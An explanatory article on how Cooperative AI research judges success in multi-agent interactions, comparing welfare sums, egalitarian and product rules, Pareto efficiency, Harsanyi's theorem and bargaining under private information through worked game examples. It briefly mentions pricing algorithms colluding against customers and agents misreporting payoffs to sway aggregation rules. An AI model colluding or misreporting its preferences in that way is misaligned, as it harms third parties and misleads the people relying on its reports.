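# Success criteria for multi-agent cooperation: welfare sums, Pareto efficiency, fairness and conflict avoidance

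## What has to be decided before agents can be called cooperative?

Cooperation is joint action that leaves the parties better off than if each acted alone. Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied it for decades, often using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Around 2020, some artificial intelligence researchers began studying it under the name Cooperative AI. They expected people and companies to delegate negotiations and shared tasks to software agents, which would then have to deal with other people's agents. Researchers in the field train agents to cooperate and measure how well they do. Both tasks require a success criterion, a rule for deciding which possible result of an interaction is the good one. Several criteria are in use, and they conflict, so the same agent can be rated highly cooperative or obstinate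 depending on which is applied.

### Payoffs and mixed motives

A payoff, or utility, is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent, according to that agent's own preferences. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a program. An outcome with payoffs (4, 1) is worth 4 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. The numbers represent preferences, not money, and a unit doesn't necessarily mean the same to both agents.

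*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the field's agenda, sorts situations by how far the agents' payoffs rise and fall together. Under pure common interest, whatever is better for one agent is better for all of them. Under pure conflict, one agent's gain is always another's loss, as in chess. All other situations are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. For example, people who fish the same lake to feed their families all want the stock to last, but each wants a bigger catch. This example comes from *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in an introductory course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also counts nearly all families, sports teams and workplaces as mixed-motive.

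Pure conflict, in which players have no common interest, is relatively rare. If two players have two options each, and only their rankings of the four outcomes matter, there are 144 distinct games. Dafoe and colleagues note that the great majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because two of the three can usually gain by cooperating, even if only against the third. Machine learning research had nonetheless given conflict considerable attention. In a rough keyword count of citations to multi-agent work, Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10 to 15% of those from machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% of those from economics papers.

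The success criterion follows from the game itself when agents are pure opponents or share all their interests. In chess, an agent should win. In a team game, where every agent receives the same payoff, the agents should make that payoff as large as possible. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls team games the only setting in which the word "optimal" is unambiguous. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own preferences, and somebody has to decide how to combine them.

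### What "joint welfare" leaves open

Dafoe and colleagues define problems of cooperation as those in which agents have opportunities to improve their "joint welfare" but cannot easily do so. Cooperative AI is research that helps people and machines find ways to improve it. They wanted a technically precise scope to keep the term distinct from related ones such as "beneficial AI". They say the problem is "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents.

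An observer can recognise a cooperation problem without a theory of welfare, by finding an available outcome that every agent prefers to the one they are heading for. Two countries about to fight a war that both would rather avoid have such a problem. The difficulty starts when several outcomes would improve on the war and the countries rank them differently. A "joint" improvement may mean that each agent gains, or that the total rises even if somebody loses. Dafoe and colleagues do not choose between these readings. One passage describes bringing a population to the Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes where no agent can gain unless another loses. Another contrasts a single agent's view with that of a social planner who pursues "some notion of social welfare".

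A social welfare function is a rule that turns the list of all agents' payoffs into one score for the outcome. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, the egalitarian function takes the smallest, and a third function multiplies them. Pareto efficiency, by contrast, gives no score. An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, when no available alternative is better for some agent and worse for none, and any number of outcomes can meet this condition at once.

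A looser definition, also used in the field, describes cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. This rules out agents that give everything away at the expense of their own goals, as well as agents that exploit their partners. But it leaves "social welfare" undefined, so the definition is only as exact as the welfare function somebody chooses for it.

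The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, aims to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". Its website describes cooperative intelligence as the skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, but adds that further research is needed to "fully conceptualise and define these skills". A list of skills would not be enough, because the same skills can also be used against others. According to the announcement of the Foundation's 2022 seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, by Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, an agent that understands others well can deceive them better, and an agent that can bind itself to a peace agreement can also bind itself to a threat. Whether such a skill counts as cooperative depends on whether it raises social welfare, and therefore on which welfare function is chosen. Clifton and Martin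 called their work on definition and measurement "early-stage". The Foundation has since listed definitions and metrics of cooperation-relevant capabilities among its high-priority areas for grants, in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*.

Researchers who want to measure cooperation have to choose a criterion. According to *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), the common choice in multi-agent learning is the sum of all agents' utilities, sometimes weighted. The paper instead proposes proportional fairness, a rule from the study of resource allocation that balances the total against an even spread. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) uses a Pareto-based definition, under which two agents are compatible if, with high probability, each does as well as it would under some Pareto-efficient equilibrium. An equilibrium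 is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Behaviour that counts as cooperative under one paper's criterion can score poorly under the other's.

### One game and five verdicts

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation, makes it hard to see how success criteria disagree. With the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, two agents who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other agent gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a designer who asks for equilibrium has implicitly chosen a total of 2 over a total of 6. He presents the game as a case where criteria disagree, and equilibrium does differ from the others. But the sum, the minimum and the product of the payoffs all favor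 mutual cooperation, and Pareto efficiency accepts it along with the two outcomes where only one agent defects. Anyone who wants both agents to do well therefore knows which outcome to aim for, and the only difficulty is reaching it.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues object that research on mixed motives has relied on games like this, with a single cooperative outcome that everybody can accept. Many real situations are bargaining problems, with several Pareto-optimal agreements that the parties rank differently. Their smallest example is a lopsided version of the classic game Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach (B) and the other prefers Stravinsky (S). Each has to choose without knowing the other's choice.

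| | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two agents need to agree on which concert to attend. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing, so neither is tempted to cheat.

They can also toss a coin that both can see and use the result to choose where to go. With a fair coin, agent 1's expected payoff is 3, the average of 4 and 2, and agent 2's is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. They need to share the coin because if each agent tossed its own, they would miss each other half the time, and their expected payoffs would fall to (1.5, 0.75).

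| Standard | Both B (4, 1) | Shared fair coin (3, 1.5) | Both S (2, 2) | Different choices (0, 0) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 | Both B |
| Smallest payoff | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | Both S |
| Product of payoffs | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 | Shared fair coin |
| Pareto efficiency | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | Any of the three |
| Conflict avoidance | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | Anything but (0, 0) |

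One reason to choose a fair coin is that it maximizes the product of the agents' expected payoffs. Suppose a coin sends both agents to B with probability *p* and to S otherwise. Their expected payoffs are then 2 + 2*p* for agent 1 and 2 − *p* for agent 2. The sum is 4 + *p*, which is largest when *p* is 1 and the agents always go to B. The smaller payoff is agent 2's, 2 − *p*, which is largest when *p* is 0 and they always go to S. The product is 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at 4.5 when *p* is one half. Every coin with *p* between 0 and 1 is Pareto-optimal, because any change in *p* helps one agent and hurts the other.

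The last two rows of the table look alike only because the game is so small. Conflict avoidance requires that the parties not destroy value when an agreement better for all was available, which here means avoiding (0, 0). If there were a third concert, worth (1, 1) if both attend, going to it together would be Pareto inefficient, since (2, 2) is better for both. It would still satisfy conflict avoidance, because a dull concert doesn't destroy value.

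This game is hard because its payoffs are asymmetric. In the ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky, the two concerts pay (3, 2) and (2, 3). A shared fair coin gives each agent 2.5 on average, the total is 5 whichever way it lands, and Stastny and colleagues think it is plainly the most reasonable way to choose. They also show that welfare functions can rule out some options in asymmetric games. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), both would be Pareto-optimal, but the second has a lower total, a wider gap and a lower minimum payoff. No welfare function that treats the agents alike would prefer it, so the second agent would have no principle to justify holding out for 11. In the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2), welfare functions don't settle the choice this way, because a respectable principle supports each option.

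Suppose one company builds agent 1 to maximise the sum of payoffs and another builds agent 2 to maximise the smallest payoff. Agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays S. By the looser definition, both could fairly be called cooperatively intelligent, since each pursues the outcome that is best for itself and also best by its builders' measure of social welfare. Together they get (0, 0), and Stastny and colleagues went on to produce failures of this kind with learning agents. An outside observer would have trouble telling whether agent 1 plays B to maximise the total or to get its own payoff of 4, because it behaves the same way in both cases.

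One way to evaluate cooperation without choosing a welfare function is to classify the possible strategies beforehand as cooperative or non-cooperative. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) takes this approach in a contest where language-model agents met unfamiliar partners in simulated negotiations and collective-action problems. It scores an agent by the share of the population that plays jointly cooperative strategies. As the paper notes, this avoids well-known problems with comparing one agent's welfare with another's. The method is sensible where people already agree on which behaviour is cooperative. In the concert game, B and S have an equal claim to the label, so an evaluator who calls only one of them cooperative is still choosing a standard.

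Every standard therefore depends on answers to some prior questions, even if its users haven't noticed them. One is how to compare the agents' payoffs. If agent 2's numbers were three times as large, which might reflect only a different scale, the payoffs at the concerts would be (4, 3) and (2, 6), and the sum would be largest at S instead of B. Another is what the gains are measured from. The product is largest at the fair coin because both agents get 0 when they fail to agree, but if agent 2 could secure 1 by staying at home, B would bring it no gain, and the product of the gains would be largest at S. A third question is who is counted. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that pricing algorithms which cooperate with each other are colluding, and the customers who pay for it do not appear in the firms' table of payoffs. It is also open whether AI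 models themselves should be counted, since Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, call the question of whether they have any welfare "uncertain and contested". The last question is whether the process matters as well as the result, since a (2, 2) that agent 2 extracted with a threat scores the same on the table above as a (2, 2) that both agents reached by talking. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, reserve the word cooperation for the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones, and deny that it means arriving at any particular one.

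## Can the agents' payoffs be added up?

The sum of payoffs, the usual criterion in multi-agent learning, favoured Bach in the concert game. Bach gives agent 1 a payoff of 4 and agent 2 a payoff of 1, but adding these makes sense only if both payoffs use units of the same size, which can't be determined from the agents' preferences.

### Where the numbers come from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to turn a person's ranking of gambles into numbers. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the method with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, with apples in between. We give the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut 0, then find the gamble between them that she likes exactly as much as getting an apple for sure. If that gamble offers a 70% chance of the banana, an apple has utility 0.7 for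 her. As long as her preferences meet a few consistency conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory, she will always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The endpoints were arbitrary. With the banana at 100 and the coconut at 40, the apple would come out at 82, and the new numbers would predict the same choices. In general, if *u* describes someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Ann's choices fix the proportions within her own scale, but they don't show how a unit on her scale compares with one on Bob's.

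Adding a constant *b* to one agent's payoffs doesn't change how a sum ranks the outcomes. If agent 2's payoffs all rise by 10, so does every total, and the order stays the same. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that utilitarians need to compare people's gains and losses, so they need common units but not a common zero point. The multiplier *a*, however, can change the order, as the concert game shows.

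| Scale | Both B | Both S | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs as given | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | B |
| Agent 2's payoffs times 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 6 = 8 | S |
| Each agent's payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Tie |

Any multiplier above 2 would send the friends to Stravinsky. At exactly 2, the concerts' payoffs are (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the game is an ordinary, symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. So if the payoffs express only each friend's own preferences, the lopsidedness that made this game hard is an effect of the units. Calling the game lopsided requires the further claim that agent 1 really gains more from a good concert than agent 2 does.

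The egalitarian rule also depends on such claims. If agent 2's payoffs are tripled, the smaller payoff is 3 at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky, so the rule switches from Stravinsky to Bach, while the sum switches the other way. The rule also needs a common zero point, because applying it requires identifying which agent is worse off. Only the product of the gains ranks the outcomes the same way regardless of the multipliers.

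### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three premises:

1. Each individual's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. So does the social ranking, which a planner or impartial observer would use to choose for everyone.
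3. If every individual finds one gamble at least as good as another, the social ranking puts it at least as high, and strictly higher if somebody finds it better. This is the Pareto principle, applied before anyone knows how the gambles turn out.

From these it follows that the social ranking orders gambles by a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, with positive weights.

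Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no algebra. Like Ann, Bob likes bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. Consider two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the second, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both gambles give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each finds the two gambles equally good, so by the third premise they are equally good socially. If two coconuts count as zero, the social value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry must therefore equal the value of replacing only Ann's coconut with an apple plus the value of replacing only Bob's with a strawberry. When only Ann's fruit varies, the social ranking has to follow hers, so the first of these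 values is her utility times a constant. The same is true for Bob, and adding the two values gives the weighted sum.

The premises don't determine Ann's constant, which is the social value of giving her a banana while Bob gets a coconut. In the concert game, a planner who weights the agents equally chooses B, one who gives agent 2 triple weight chooses S, and both satisfy all three premises. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that the weights may even depend on what people want. A planner could nearly ignore people with "bad taste", or give extra weight to someone whose preferences differ from everybody else's. We can always write the result as a plain sum by building the weights into the units, but this only hides the choice of weights.

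The theorem does rule out some alternatives to adding payoffs. Suppose a planner scores each outcome by its smallest payoff and must choose between a certain (2, 2) and a fair coin toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4). Both possible results of the toss score 1, so the planner chooses (2, 2), although each agent expects 2.5 from the toss and would prefer it. This breaks the third premise. The planner could instead average each agent's payoffs first and then take the smaller average. The toss then scores 2.5 even though each of its possible results scores 1, which breaks the second premise. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that a benevolent AI should normalise people's utilities and add them, because any other method can lead it to a choice that is bad for everyone.

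Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among those who doubt the second premise, that a social ranking should satisfy these axioms. People who think a shared coin toss is fairer than simply going to either concert also reject the premise, unless they count the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome.

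In his better-known objection, which John Weymark later formalised, Sen accepts the theorem's premises and proof but disputes what it is about. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, whereas von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent how people choose between gambles. Someone may prefer a certain £400 to an even chance of £1,000 because the extra money would do little for her or because she dislikes gambling, and her utilities are the same either way. Other numbers can also represent her ranking. Squaring positive utilities, for example, preserves their order, but a planner who used the squares would no longer be maximising a plain weighted sum. Sen therefore called the result "primarily a representation theorem", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*.

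Harsanyi replied that Sen would have planners maximise a weighted sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare. He called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks the reply misses Sen's point but still sides with Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't pick out any one numerical scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to propose one. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen formally. They start with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, in the old utilitarian sense, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. The welfare numbers then have to be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and any other observer who meets the conditions must use a weighted sum of them.

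If payoffs stand only for preferences, Sen's objection matters less, since nobody claims that the total measures welfare. The missing weights matter in either case, and Harsanyi's defenders don't supply them. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, and Fleurbaey and Mongin say they haven't shown that the weights are equal.

### Can anyone compare two minds?

The weights have to come from interpersonal comparisons, claims that one agent's gain is larger or smaller than another's. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that science can't establish such claims, because nobody can look into another person's mind. Binmore (2009) opens *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with an earlier statement of the worry by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, who said that one might as well "add 20 apples to 20 pears" as add one man's happiness to another's.

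Harsanyi answers that people compare different people's utilities all the time. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, for example, will ask which friend would enjoy it most. He supposes that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and psychological characteristics, through laws that are the same for everyone. We know little about these laws, so our comparisons will often be wrong, especially for people from a very different background, but that doesn't make them meaningless. He concedes that when people say they love a very esoteric kind of abstract art, an outsider may have no way to tell whether they greatly enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Ng also defends comparison in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, and adopts the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice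 as a common unit.

Robbins was less hostile to comparing people's utility than his reputation suggests. In a reply to a fellow economist, reprinted in 1997 as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of their disagreement "very slender". He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists presented this as an ethical principle, not a scientific finding.

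Harsanyi's answer works for people because they share the same basic psychological laws. Software agents may have no such laws in common. Their designers can read every number in each agent's reward function, the rule that scores what happens to it, and still not know whether 10 points for one agent are worth more than 5 for another.

### Ways of fixing the scale

One option is to measure every gain by what the agent would pay for it. Suppose each unit of payoff in the concert game is worth £10, so that Bach is worth £40 to agent 1 and £10 to agent 2, and Stravinsky is worth £20 to each. If both go to Bach and agent 1 pays agent 2 £15, each ends up £25 better off, which beats Stravinsky for both of them. The strongest argument for using the sum is that when agents can pay each other, a larger total can leave everyone with more. If no money changes hands, adding up pounds assumes that a pound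 matters equally to everybody, and a rich agent's whims can outweigh a poor agent's needs. Agents will also overstate their valuations if they don't have to pay. Economists have designed payment rules under which each agent does best by reporting honestly, because it is charged for the loss its report causes the others, but these rules need a means of payment and someone to collect it.

Another option is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, and then add them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) named this rule in *Relative Utilitarianism* and showed that it is the only one to satisfy a weakened version of the conditions that Kenneth Arrow had proved no voting rule could meet. Börgers and Choo derive it more simply. They consider a planner who shifts probability from one agent's best outcome to its worst in order to shift probability from another agent's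 worst outcome to its best. If the rate at which the planner would trade these probabilities depends only on the two agents' own preferences, ignores redundant options and treats all agents alike, it must be one to one. They stress that this describes how a planner might compare people, not how anyone should. Their proof needs at least three agents and more than six times as many options as agents, so it doesn't cover the two friends.

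The rule assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone. If one person slightly prefers ice cream with nuts and another is allergic to nuts, the rule gives the taste and the allergy the same weight. Options that nobody ends up choosing can also change the result. If the concert game also includes an opera with payoffs of (0, 4) when both attend, agent 2's range runs up to 4, so Bach scores 1 + 0.25, Stravinsky 0.5 + 0.5 and the opera 0 + 1. Bach now wins, whereas before it tied with Stravinsky, because agent 2's strong preference for the opera reduces its influence over the choice between the other two concerts. Dhillon and Mertens accept this dependence on other options because they think the strength of a preference can only be seen by comparison with them.

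Rescaling stops an agent from gaining by multiplying all its reported payoffs, but the agent can still misreport their relative sizes. In the original game, agent 2 could claim that going to Bach together is as bad for it as missing agent 1. Bach's total would then fall from 1.5 to 1, leaving Stravinsky with the higher total. Agent 1 could make the same claim about Stravinsky, and if both lied, the totals would be tied again.

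Variance normalisation subtracts each agent's average payoff and divides by the standard deviation instead of the range, so that every agent's payoffs vary equally across the possible outcomes. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, define a family of normalisations that includes this one, and use it to compare an AI agent's preferences with those of the person it acts for. Applied to the four cells of the concert game, variance normalisation again produces a tie. The two methods give different results when one agent cares about a single thing. Suppose there are ten equally weighted outcomes. Agent 1 wants just one of them, while agent 2 is equally happy with any of five. Range normalisation makes getting what it wants worth 1 to each agent. Under variance normalisation it is worth about 3.3 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, so an agent can gain by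 pretending to have only one wish. The method also requires a principled way to list the outcomes, because splitting one outcome into two nearly identical versions changes the standard deviation, and with it each agent's weight.

### Adding rewards in multi-agent learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error to collect rewards, and the designer usually sets the payoff scale by writing the rewards. An agent's payoff is the total reward it can expect over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less, and researchers add these totals across agents. Sourbut and colleagues use the average, which ranks outcomes the same way when the number of agents is fixed. If the designer gives every agent 1 point per coin, the sum is the number of coins collected, regardless of which agent collects them. This is reasonable when one designer builds all the agents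 and wants as many coins as possible, because the sum then measures how well the designer's goal is met, and nobody has to claim that the agents benefit equally.

Adding up payoffs is much less reasonable when different companies build the agents. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 100 doesn't change which behaviour is best for it, though it may affect how smoothly the agent learns. A company could therefore inflate its agent's rewards without losing anything, and anyone who maximised the raw sum would favour that agent.

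The scale of the rewards can even determine which agent counts as a defector. Stastny and colleagues build on a learning method that trains a pair of agents to maximise the sum of their rewards and treats the resulting behaviour as cooperation. An agent using this method punishes partners that depart from that behaviour. In the concert game as given, it would punish a partner for insisting on Stravinsky, but if agent 2's rewards were tripled, it would punish a partner for insisting on Bach.

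Computer scientists also use the sum to measure how much self-interest lowers a group's total payoff. The price of anarchy, which Sourbut and colleagues trace to work by Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou in 1999, is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium achieves the best possible total. In the prisoner's dilemma, the price of anarchy is 6/2, or 3. In the concert game it is 5/4, leaving aside equilibria in which the agents choose at random. Tripling agent 2's payoffs changes it to 8/7 and makes Bach the worse equilibrium instead of Stravinsky.

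Because the price of anarchy is a ratio, it also depends on the zero point. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't change the agents' choices or the order of the totals, but it lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to about 1.2. The measure suits problems like road traffic, where delay is measured in minutes, which have a natural zero and are the same length for every driver. With utilities, the price of anarchy means little unless the researcher can justify both the unit and the zero point.

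### Who looks cooperative by this standard?

An agent that always maximises the sum will give up 10 points so that a stranger can gain 11. It will also take 10 points from someone else if the stranger, or the agent itself, would gain 11. Each of these acts raises the total by 1, so by this standard they are equally cooperative. Suppose the lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets 7 instead of 5. Exploitation then produces a total of 7, against 6 for mutual cooperation, so the best pair of agents is an exploiter and a willing victim. Over many rounds they could take turns and average 3.5 each, but the total would be the same if one of them were exploited every time.

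Maximising the sum also favours whichever agent gets the most out of a resource. Philosophers call the extreme case a utility monster, a being that enjoys everything so much more than others do that the total is largest when it gets everything. Among people this is a thought experiment, but a programmer can create one by multiplying an agent's rewards by a large number. The 0-to-1 scale prevents this because no agent can then gain more than 1.

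Researchers who adopt the sum can give every agent the group's total as its own reward, which turns a mixed-motive problem into a team game. The main difficulties are then technical, such as working out which agent's action raised the total, or getting many agents to coordinate without a central controller. Solving these problems is useful for anyone who runs a fleet of warehouse robots. Sourbut and colleagues cite cooperation between agents with the same objective as an example of research that studies one problem in isolation, and consider its assumptions increasingly unrealistic now that different people's agents meet. A company that sells a negotiating agent can't expect to keep a customer if it trains the agent to give up 10 of that customer's points so that a stranger can gain 11.

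## What does Pareto efficiency settle, and what does it leave open?

A company may not want its agent to give up a customer's points to help a stranger, but it loses nothing if the agent helps the stranger without reducing the customer's points. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is possible, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes.

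To apply the Pareto criterion, we only need to know which of two outcomes each agent prefers. Both friends in the concert game prefer (2, 2) to (0, 0), and they still would if we multiplied one friend's payoffs by a million. According to Econlib, an online economics library, this is why Robbins's criticism of interpersonal comparisons did not undermine the Pareto criterion.

The criterion still rests on the value judgement that people's preferences are what counts. *Economics as a moral science* (2013), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls this the textbook example of a value judgement that economists don't sufficiently acknowledge. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, points out that a smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for him on the whole. A change that everybody prefers can therefore leave people worse off. The gap between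 what is preferred and what is better can be wider with software, because an agent's preferences are whatever its designers wrote or trained into it.

### How much the standard allows

The Pareto criterion leaves most pairs of outcomes unranked. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation at (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection at (1, 1). The outcome where only agent 1 defects, (5, 0), is also efficient, but it isn't a Pareto improvement on (1, 1) because agent 2 loses a point. A mediator who moved the agents from (1, 1) to (5, 0) would reach an efficient outcome by harming agent 2.

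The lopsided pair of outcomes from Stastny and colleagues, (15, 10) and (1, 11), shows how permissive Pareto efficiency is. Both outcomes are efficient because each agent prefers a different one, yet moving from the first to the second lowers agent 1's payoff by 14 points and raises agent 2's by only one.

Stastny and colleagues had to add impartiality to rule out (1, 11). An impartial rule scores (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both agents. But treating (1, 11) and (11, 1) as equal only makes sense if a point is worth the same to both agents. Dividing agent 1's payoffs by 20 doesn't affect its preferences, but it changes the outcomes to (0.75, 10) and (0.05, 11). The argument then no longer works, and the second outcome has the larger total. Rescaling doesn't change which outcomes are efficient, because efficiency doesn't depend on comparing agent 1's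 loss with agent 2's gain.

If the agents can toss coins to choose between outcomes, every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of their payoffs. On the original scale, (1, 11) has the highest weighted sum when agent 2's weight is more than 14 times agent 1's. Requiring efficiency therefore means maximising a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but it doesn't determine the weights.

### When agents can pay each other

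Suppose a point is worth £1 to each agent and they can pay each other freely. Starting from (1, 11), they could switch to the first outcome and agent 1 could pay agent 2 £2, leaving them with 13 and 12. Both would gain, so (1, 11) is no longer efficient. The same is true of any outcome with less than the largest total, so with free payments an outcome is efficient exactly when its total is the largest available. Efficiency then settles what the agents should do but not how they should divide the total, since a split of 25 and 0 is as efficient as 13 and 12.

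An efficient outcome can again fall short of the largest sum when agent 1 has no money, when the law forbids the payment, or when an extra pound matters less to an agent the more it already has. Economists sometimes approve a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. By that test, going from (1, 11) to (15, 10) is an improvement even if agent 2 never receives its £2. The test amounts to maximising the sum in pounds, and agent 2 has no reason to accept it.

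### What private information costs

Even agents who can pay each other may fail to reach the Pareto frontier, because neither knows how much the other wants a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a simple trade in which a seller owns one object and a buyer wants it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but treats the other's value as a random draw from a known range. Both care only about their expected gain in money.

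Myerson and Satterthwaite looked for a bargaining procedure that meets four conditions:

1. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
2. Each trader does best to report its value honestly, if the other does.
3. Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
4. No outsider puts in money.

If the two ranges of values overlap, no procedure meets all four conditions. The second condition doesn't exclude any results, because if traders bluff under some procedure, we can replace it with one that collects their true values and adjusts them as the traders would have, with the same results.

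To see why the conditions clash, consider a buyer that has to pay whatever it says the object is worth. It will understate its value. The procedure can prevent this by charging the buyer the seller's value, which is the lowest report that would still have won. Likewise, it can pay the seller the buyer's value. If the object is worth £40 to the seller and £60 to the buyer, the buyer pays £40 and the seller receives £60. Each gains £20, but the trade creates only £20 in total, so somebody else has to supply the other £20. If each value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, the average shortfall over all possible pairs of values is £16.67, or 1/6 of the range, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure satisfying the first three conditions can work with a smaller subsidy.

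Without a subsidy, the traders can do no better on average than in a simple game analysed by the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus £25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus £8.33. They therefore trade only when the buyer's value is higher by at least £25, a quarter of the range. With values of £40 and £60, the seller asks for £51.67 and the buyer offers £48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of £20.

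| Procedure | When they trade | Chance of a trade | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values known | Buyer's value is higher | 1/2 | 1/6 of the range (£16.67) |
| Best without a subsidy | Buyer's value is higher by £25 or more | 9/32 | 9/64 of the range (£14.06) |
| Fixed price of £50 | Seller's value is below £50 and buyer's is above | 1/4 | 1/8 of the range (£12.50) |

Private information prevents 7 in every 16 worthwhile trades, but it reduces the possible gain by only about 16%, because the missed trades are the least valuable.

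The result depends on the values being spread over their ranges. If the seller's value is either £1 or £4 and the buyer's is either £0 or £3, they can make every worthwhile deal by trading at £2 whenever both are willing. The result also depends on there being only two traders. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several proofs that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and one that an outside party able to cover shortfalls can make efficient trade possible when the expected gains are large. But many important negotiations have only two sides, and *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) still treats private information as a serious obstacle to mutually beneficial deals.

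Suppose an evaluator can read both agents' reward functions and sees them forgo the £20. The outcome is inefficient, but it's harder to say that the agents failed. If both had named their true values, they would have traded whenever it was worthwhile, and each would gain £8.33 on average. However, a buyer that expects an honest seller does best to offer two-thirds of its own value. The buyer's average gain then rises to £11.11, while the honest seller's falls to £3.70, a loss borne by the customers of the company that built the seller.

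A more reasonable benchmark for self-interested agents is £14.06, the most they could average. Two agents that average £14 over many deals have done about as well as the situation permits, while an average of £10 would mean they had bargained badly. A single failed deal doesn't show how well they bargain. To do better than £14.06, they would need a different situation, such as one where each can prove to the other how much it values the item. This might be easier for programs than for people, because a program could let its counterpart inspect its instructions on what to accept. But a seller who badly needs the money would have good reason to refuse.

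### Owners with different beliefs

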